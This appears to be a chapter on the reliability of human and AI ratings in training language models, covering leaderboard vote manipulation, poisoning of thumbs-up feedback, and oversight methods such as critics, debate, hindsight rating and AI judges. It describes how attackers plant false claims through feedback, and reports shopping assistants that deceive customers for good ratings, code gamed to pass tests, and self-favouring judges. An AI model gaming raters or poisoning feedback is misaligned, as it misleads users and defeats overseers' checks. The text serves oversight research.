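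The site can also look for people whose votes differ from everyone else's. This catches a careless attacker, but one who votes normally except when the target appears looks much like an honest visitor. The first study therefore simulated publishing slightly altered scores, so that an attacker who copied the public ranking would give himself away. Larger alterations caught more attackers but made the ranking less accurate.

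Min and colleagues tried discarding votes that contradicted a strong expectation about which model would win. Even under the strictest setting, their more efficient attack still raised a model six or seven places. This defense also discards sincere votes for the unexpected winner. It would probably have discarded the two votes that decided first place in Huang and colleagues' study, whether they were misclicks or sincere opinions. It would also slow the rise of a weak model that had really improved.

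In January 2025, Arena said it knew of no attempt to manipulate its ranking. No confirmed case seems to have become public since, but this is weak evidence that none has occurred, because a careful attacker would try to look like an ordinary voter. The site already had bot protection, usage limits and checks for malicious users, and was adding logins and more tests to block bots. According to the first study, no defense could reliably stop an attacker who could afford to hire real people to vote.

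### Poisoned feedback

A false vote on Arena misleads people who read the ranking. A false thumbs-up can do more harm if the company trains its model on it, because it may change the answers everyone gets. *FDI* (2024) showed that attackers could corrupt programming assistants through user feedback.

In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) tested whether one ordinary user could manipulate a language model through thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The user, who can't edit the training data or write the model's answers, leads the model to produce a false statement, gives it a thumbs up, and gives the true alternative a thumbs down. After training on such ratings, the model repeated the false claims in other contexts. The attack also worked for fake financial news and code with security flaws.

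The researchers first tested the attack by putting examples directly into the training data. The model then chose the false claim on 97% of multiple-choice questions and gave it in 93% of open answers. These figures are an upper limit on what a user with only a feedback button could achieve. The model's score on a general knowledge test fell only from 63.2% to 62.9%, so a company that checked only overall performance would not have noticed the attack.

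The experimental conditions favored the attacker. The researchers used models with about seven billion parameters, simulated the feedback and trained directly on it. In their main experiments, they poisoned 200 of the 2,000 training examples, or 10%. One user could hardly supply that share of the ratings on a service with hundreds of millions of users, and a company might filter the ratings or combine them with other rewards. OpenAI's use of thumbs-up and thumbs-down data in 2025 shows that such feedback can reach training, but it doesn't show that one person could control the result.

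Still, a large number of honest ratings may protect less than one would expect. Hillel and colleagues cite research suggesting that whether poisoned training data works depends on the number of bad examples rather than their share of the total. If that is also true of feedback, 200 false ratings could matter even among millions. Honest ratings are also unlikely to cover every subject. Millions of people may rate emails and recipes while nobody else asks about the small company that an attacker wants to lie about, which would leave no honest ratings to counter the false ones.

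A company could limit how many ratings from each account enter training. With a limit of five, an attacker would need 40 accounts to supply 200 ratings. But the limit would also reduce the influence of a pharmacist who spends her evenings marking down answers that give wrong doses. The company could also look for sudden clusters of approval for the same unusual claim, and have someone check the claim before training on it.

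## Can raters be helped to judge what they cannot check?

AI systems now write programs of several thousand lines and reports full of specialist claims, which take far longer to judge than the tone of an email. At three minutes per claim, checking a report with 200 claims takes ten hours, and some claims may need a tax lawyer or a chemist. If a company wants a rating after twenty minutes, that rating will mostly reflect whether the report looks right.

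Hiring experienced people helps only up to a point. OpenAI had contractors with a median of five years' Python experience review programs written by ChatGPT, and they typically spent about fifty minutes on each program. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) reported that the contractors still caught substantially fewer planted bugs than AI models did.

Researchers use the term scalable oversight for methods of supervising a system whose work people can't fully check themselves. Most of these methods use AI to help the rater. But that AI may share the blind spots of the system the rater is judging, or may persuade the rater of something false.

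### AI critics

An AI critic reads an answer and lists its flaws for the rater. OpenAI's CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4, was an early example. To train it, contractors inserted subtle bugs into programs written by ChatGPT, described each bug, and ranked several critiques of the altered program. Because they knew what the bugs were, the contractors could tell a useful critique from one that only sounded expert.

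Contractors preferred CriticGPT's critiques of ChatGPT's naturally occurring mistakes to human critiques 63% of the time. Contractors who started from a CriticGPT critique also wrote more thorough reviews than those who worked alone. But McAleese and colleagues didn't test whether ratings made with CriticGPT's help produce a better chatbot, because that would have been too expensive.

They also ran the critic on answers that one rater had called "flawless". When it reported a problem, contractors reviewed the answer again with the critique, and in 24% of cases they found a problem that substantially lowered the rating. Second raters who saw no critique gave similarly poor ratings to only 6% of "flawless" answers. This comparison overstates the critic's advantage, because the 24% seems to cover only answers that it had flagged. If it flagged a quarter of all the answers, it helped contractors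 find substantial problems in 6% of the total, the same share as second raters found without it, but contractors had to review only a quarter as many answers.

CriticGPT also invented bugs and raised trivial complaints much more often than people did. Contractors working with CriticGPT fell in between. Longer critiques caught more real bugs but contained more false ones, and the researchers didn't know what balance would be best for training.

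False alarms matter most when serious errors are rare. Suppose 50 programs in 1,000 have a serious bug, and a critic catches 40 of them but also flags a fifth of the 950 sound programs. That makes 230 warnings, only 40 of them real. At ten minutes each, they would take a rater about 38 hours to investigate. If she gets tired and starts dismissing them, she will be right about five times in six, but the rest of the time she will miss a serious bug.

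A critic's opinion can also mislead a rater who would have done better alone. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind study, tested this with an AI fact-checker that searched the web, picked out quotations, explained its reasoning and gave a verdict. Crowdworkers saw different parts of its output for 280 sentences on which it was uncertain. Seeing the quotations, reasoning and verdict raised their accuracy from 71% to 86% when the verdict was right, but significantly lowered it when the verdict was wrong. Overall, their accuracy did not measurably improve.

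Showing only the search results and quotations worked better than including the reasoning and verdict. It raised accuracy to 79% when the fact-checker was right and did no detectable harm when it was wrong. For the father with the bottle of paracetamol, a critic should therefore point to the words "250 mg per 5 ml" on the label rather than say the answer is bad, because he can read the label himself even if the critic is wrong about something else.

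Still, whoever chooses the evidence influences what the rater thinks about. *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026) reports from a feasibility study that a detailed AI critique can cover a lot of evidence while steering human supervisors towards particular issues. A rater who works through the critic's list may not look for a flaw that isn't on it. Training a chatbot on that rater's scores could then reward mistakes that the critic tends to miss.

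### Debate

In debate, which Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, two AI systems argue for opposing answers and a judge decides between them. Suppose a father asks how much medicine to give his child, and one system says 10 ml and the other 4.8 ml. He knows no pharmacology, but the second system can point him to the dose on the label. Debate should work if a false answer has a weak point that the opponent can find and the judge can check.

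In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested debate on little-known developments in science and technology. One copy of Claude Opus 4.5 defended a true statement and another defended a false one, in three turns of up to 100 words each. The researchers balanced the judges so that about half began with a mistaken view of the general topic. For comparison, other judges questioned a single AI adviser, which argued for the false statement half the time.

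| Human judges | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Single adviser | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Debate, with a weighted vote among several judges | 45.8% | 65.3% |

Debate helped, but individual judges still scored only 57.6%, and guessing would have scored 50%. Their percentages fit a group of 92 people, which is too few to show clearly that 57.6% is better than chance. The debate group also started ten points below the adviser group, so it had more room to improve. The weighted vote did better than individual judges, which suggests that a company using debate should pay for more than one judge.

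The single adviser is also a weak baseline. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes that in earlier experiments with human advisers, many of the judges' errors arose because the adviser obscured the relevant evidence. Unlike this adviser, an ordinary chatbot is not assigned to defend a false answer half the time. If the chatbot is right 75% of the time, someone who always agrees with it will be too, and a useful method has to do better than that.

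In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) tested a more realistic case, with questions that GPT-4 answered correctly 75% of the time. The 192 participants knew that it was usually but not always right. Some read its arguments for both answers before they questioned it, which made them more accurate when GPT-4 was wrong but gave them no overall advantage. In Jain and colleagues' study, a one-turn debate between two versions of the fact-checker also did not help, and people may have ignored the debate.

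Carro and colleagues' review of earlier work suggests that debate helps most when the debaters can use easily verified quotations from a text the judge hasn't seen. Without that advantage, debate hasn't consistently done better than letting the judge answer directly. Some debaters trained to win also learned to exploit the judge's weaknesses.

Replacing the human judge with a weaker AI model doesn't reliably fix this. In Carro and colleagues' experiments, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85% to 90%. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85% to 79%, though the fall could be chance. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites a comparison of oversight methods in four games. Debate had the highest success rate for a given gap in ability, but every method did worse as the supervised system became stronger, which is when people most need help.

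### Rating after the consequences

A shopping assistant can get a good rating by making a false promise because customers rate it before the product arrives. In *RLHS* (reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation), Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) therefore propose asking for the rating after the customer knows how the purchase turned out.

Suppose a customer wants a television with 8K resolution. A suitable one is worth 1 point to her and an unsuitable one −1. If she thinks a television has probability q of being suitable, she expects q − (1 − q) = 2q − 1 points from buying it. An honest chatbot tells her that nothing in the shop has 8K, so she buys nothing and gets 0. A dishonest one raises q to 0.9, so she buys a television expecting 0.8 points but gets −1. Training on her first impression favors the lie by 0.8 points, while training on the outcome favors honesty by 1 point.

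Waiting for real outcomes is slow and sometimes harmful, so Liang and colleagues simulated them. They used a large language model to play the customers and predict what would happen after each purchase. They trained one version of a small shopping assistant on ratings given before the simulated outcome and another on ratings given after it. They then tested both versions on 200 people, who asked the assistant about products, decided whether to buy, and rated the assistant. Buyers then learned whether the product met their requirement. Everyone rated the assistant again, and buyers could return the product.

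| | Assistant trained on immediate ratings | Assistant trained on hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| First rating, out of 5 | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Second rating, out of 5 | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Actual value to the customer | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The actual value is −1 for an unsuitable product, 0 for buying nothing, and up to 1 for a suitable product at the lowest price. The first ratings, given at the end of the conversation, were almost identical, so a company that looked only at those ratings couldn't have told which assistant was cheating its customers.

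Simulated outcomes help even if the simulator is the same model as the assistant, because the developer can hide the conversation from the simulator. If the assistant lies about a television's resolution, the customer's expectations rise but the simulated television doesn't improve, so the assistant gains nothing by exaggerating. Liang and colleagues show that this works even when the simulator makes mistakes.

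But simulation by the same model doesn't correct those mistakes. If a model wrongly treats 10 ml of the father's syrup as containing 240 mg, it will recommend 10 ml and then simulate a child who recovers. The father would give a high rating both before and after the simulation, whereas a real outcome could reveal the error. Training on such ratings could also teach an assistant to steer customers towards whatever the simulator overrates. For example, if its simulations never show one brand of television breaking, an assistant will get higher ratings by recommending that brand.

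The shopping test avoided most of this difficulty because a table listed each product's features and the outcome depended on one of them. Few decisions are that simple, and Liang and colleagues acknowledge that longer, more complicated chains of events would need a more flexible simulation. Raters can't always rely on real outcomes instead, since it would be wrong to give a child an overdose to get a more accurate rating. Rewarding later results also brings back the incentive to influence the rater.

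### Asking for a verdict before showing the AI's

People who see an AI's answer first tend to stay close to it, a tendency psychologists call anchoring. In another study by Recchia and colleagues, participants read GPT-4's answers and then researched the claims online. They became more confident in the answers, even the wrong ones, whether or not GPT-4 had guided their research.

An interface can reduce anchoring by making raters record their own judgments before they see any help. Tamber, Puri and colleagues (2026) did this in *PrivacyAlign*, where they asked 599 people to rate AI agents that send messages on someone's behalf. For example, an agent telling a client why a woman has to move a meeting might look through her email and calendar and mention her medical appointment. Raters compared two possible messages, marked whether each leaked something private or left out something necessary,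 chose the better one and explained why. The interface showed them an AI comparison of the two messages only afterwards, and they could then revise their answers.

The AI comparison listed the information in each message and noted which pieces appeared in only one of them. It did not judge what was private, so the rater could notice a detail she had overlooked without seeing an AI judgment of it, much like the crowdworkers who saw only quotations in Jain and colleagues' study.

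Jain and colleagues also cite earlier research in which people relied less on bad AI advice if they had to decide first. A company could test the order by showing a random half of its raters the comparison before they choose. Committing first protects a rater's independent judgment, but the main risk is that once she has written a paragraph defending her choice, she will not want to change it even if it is wrong.

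The method also can't reveal information missing from both messages. Tamber and colleagues' raters saw the two messages but not the long record of emails and files behind them, so they judged omissions largely by comparing the two. If both left out the meeting's new time, a rater might not notice.

### Replacing approval with a check

Computers can check some work, so a company doesn't have to rely on whether a rater finds it convincing. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics manuscripts by an unreleased model, many with machine-checked proofs. It warned that the results without such proofs could contain errors.

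A program can check a proof written in a formal language, and it accepts the proof only if every step follows from the rules, however elegant the wording. A mathematician who trusts the program doesn't have to follow a hundred pages of argument, but she still has to read the formal statement of the theorem. If the manuscript claims a result for all whole numbers and the formal version covers only even ones, the proof can be valid and still not prove the claim. She also has to judge whether the theorem was worth proving.

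Software tests give weaker assurance because they try only some possible inputs. Wen and colleagues' programming model learned to pass simple tests with faulty code. Measured outcomes cover even less. The father can confirm with a calculator that 240 mg of his syrup is 240 / 250 × 5 = 4.8 ml, but the calculation won't show him that a child with a six-day fever needs to see a doctor.

Many qualities have no such check, including tact, fairness, originality, privacy and whether the novelist's chapter is moving. In the case of privacy, a program can search a message for a list of secrets, but whether it is appropriate to reveal them can depend on who receives the message. For example, a woman may want her doctor to know about an illness that she hides from her employer.

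Tamber and colleagues compared two ways of training small models to respect privacy. One rewarded a model for including required items and leaving out forbidden ones. The other used an AI judge that could read people's ratings and explanations for earlier messages in the same situation. One model wrote messages that neither leaked private information nor omitted anything important 22% of the time with the first method and 33% with the second. AI judges with access to human ratings also measured the results, which may have favored the second method. Even so, the first method's weakness makes sense. A model can avoid most leaks by saying very little, so Tamber and colleagues had to penalize very short messages in their own training.

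### AI judges and their own answers

A company could also replace human raters altogether with AI judges, which are much cheaper. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, paid $77.81 to have two AI models score 2,000 answers, and estimated that human raters would have cost $5,000 to $7,500.

But someone still has to explain why an AI's approval should count. In Coyne's terms, an AI judge could extend its designers' judgment to new cases, or provide evidence on questions where people have tested its accuracy. It's hard to see how an AI judge could have the authority of a representative panel, since it represents nobody. The case for counting its approval is even weaker when it judges its own work or its maker's.

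Yang and colleagues measured how much models favor their own answers. Twenty models answered 100 everyday questions, and GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored every answer out of 10. The researchers treated two answers to the same question as equally good if their scores differed by no more than 0.25. Each model then compared its own answers with equally good ones from other models. It saw every pair in both orders, and a choice counted only if it was the same both times. The measure was

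self-preference = P(chooses its own answer) − P(chooses a given answer when both are from other models).

LongCat-Flash-Chat chose its own answer 74.1% of the time, against a baseline of 43.4%, so its self-preference was 30.7 percentage points. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored −22.9 points, meaning it tended to prefer other models' answers. Eight models favored themselves, nine favored other models and three were close to neutral. More capable models were not reliably fairer.

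The results depend on whether the answers really were equally good. If GPT-5 and Gemini both underrated a model's answers, that model would look biased when it correctly preferred its own. Three human experts agreed with the classification of pairs as equal or unequal in 79.8% of difficult cases, which is decent but leaves room for error.

The baseline also doesn't remove a judge's general preference for a style, although Yang and colleagues say it does. A judge that prefers long answers and writes long answers will often choose its own. When both answers come from other models, the "given" answer is equally likely to be the shorter or the longer one, so the preference for length cancels out of the baseline but stays in the first term. The score therefore mixes favoritism with a preference for the kind of answer the judge writes.

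For a company choosing a judge, that distinction may not matter much. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) found that on medical questions, every AI judge ranked its own answer more favorably than outside judges did. The paper describes this as an affinity for the judge's own output rather than recognition of it. Hiding the models' names barely reduced the bias, and judges favored answers from other models in their family about as much as their own. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) found self-preference in all the models it tested as judges of image descriptions.

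These studies found a more uniform bias than Yang and colleagues did, probably in part because they measured it differently. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) reviews evidence that simple comparisons can confuse bias with quality, since a strong model may prefer its own answer because that answer is better. Under any of these measures, a company still shouldn't let a model, or a closely related one, decide whether that model has improved.

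Yang and colleagues reduced self-preference by an average of 31.5% in strongly biased models by asking them to choose separately on relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity, then taking the majority choice. A reduction of that size would still leave LongCat's self-preference at about 21 points. Human ratings can also make AI judges more consistent with each other. In Tamber and colleagues' study, chance-corrected agreement between AI judges about leaks rose from 0.47 to 0.71 when the judges could read people's ratings of other messages and the explanations for them.

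### Choosing and combining remedies

Each remedy makes some mistakes less likely but gives an AI system, or its developer, something new to exploit.

| Remedy | Error it reduces | New way to game it | What people still decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI critic | Overlooking a flaw | Make mistakes that the critic misses | Which warnings are real |
| Debate | Believing a one-sided case | Argue well for the false side | Who won |
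| Hindsight rating | Rewarding false promises | Influence the outcome or exploit the simulator | Whether the outcome was good |
| AI analysis after the verdict | Copying the AI's opinion | Leave the flaw out of the analysis | The first verdict and any revision |
| Test or proof | Approving work that only looks right | Pass the check but miss its purpose | What to check |
| AI judge | Haste and fatigue | Write in the judge's favorite style | The judge's instructions and examples |

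A company can combine several of these methods. Jain and colleagues ran their AI fact-checker 50 times on each of 1,918 sentences and used the share of runs that agreed to measure its confidence. The fact-checker alone was right 87.7% of the time, compared with 80.6% for the majority vote of crowdworkers. But on the 280 sentences where it was least confident, the crowdworkers were right 71.3% of the time and the fact-checker 60.5%. Giving those sentences to the crowdworkers raised overall accuracy to 89.3%, and also showing them the search results and quotations raised it to 91.3%.

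The best combination changed as people got better at the task. In a later round, crowdworkers working alone had improved from 75.1% to 82.7%, and the quotations no longer helped them. Seeing the fact-checker's full analysis, with its verdict and confidence, now made them worse. A company would therefore need to keep testing its raters with and without help, on questions whose answers it knows. Jain and colleagues could do this because careful human raters had already established which of the 1,918 sentences were accurate, but no such answers would exist for work that no person can check.
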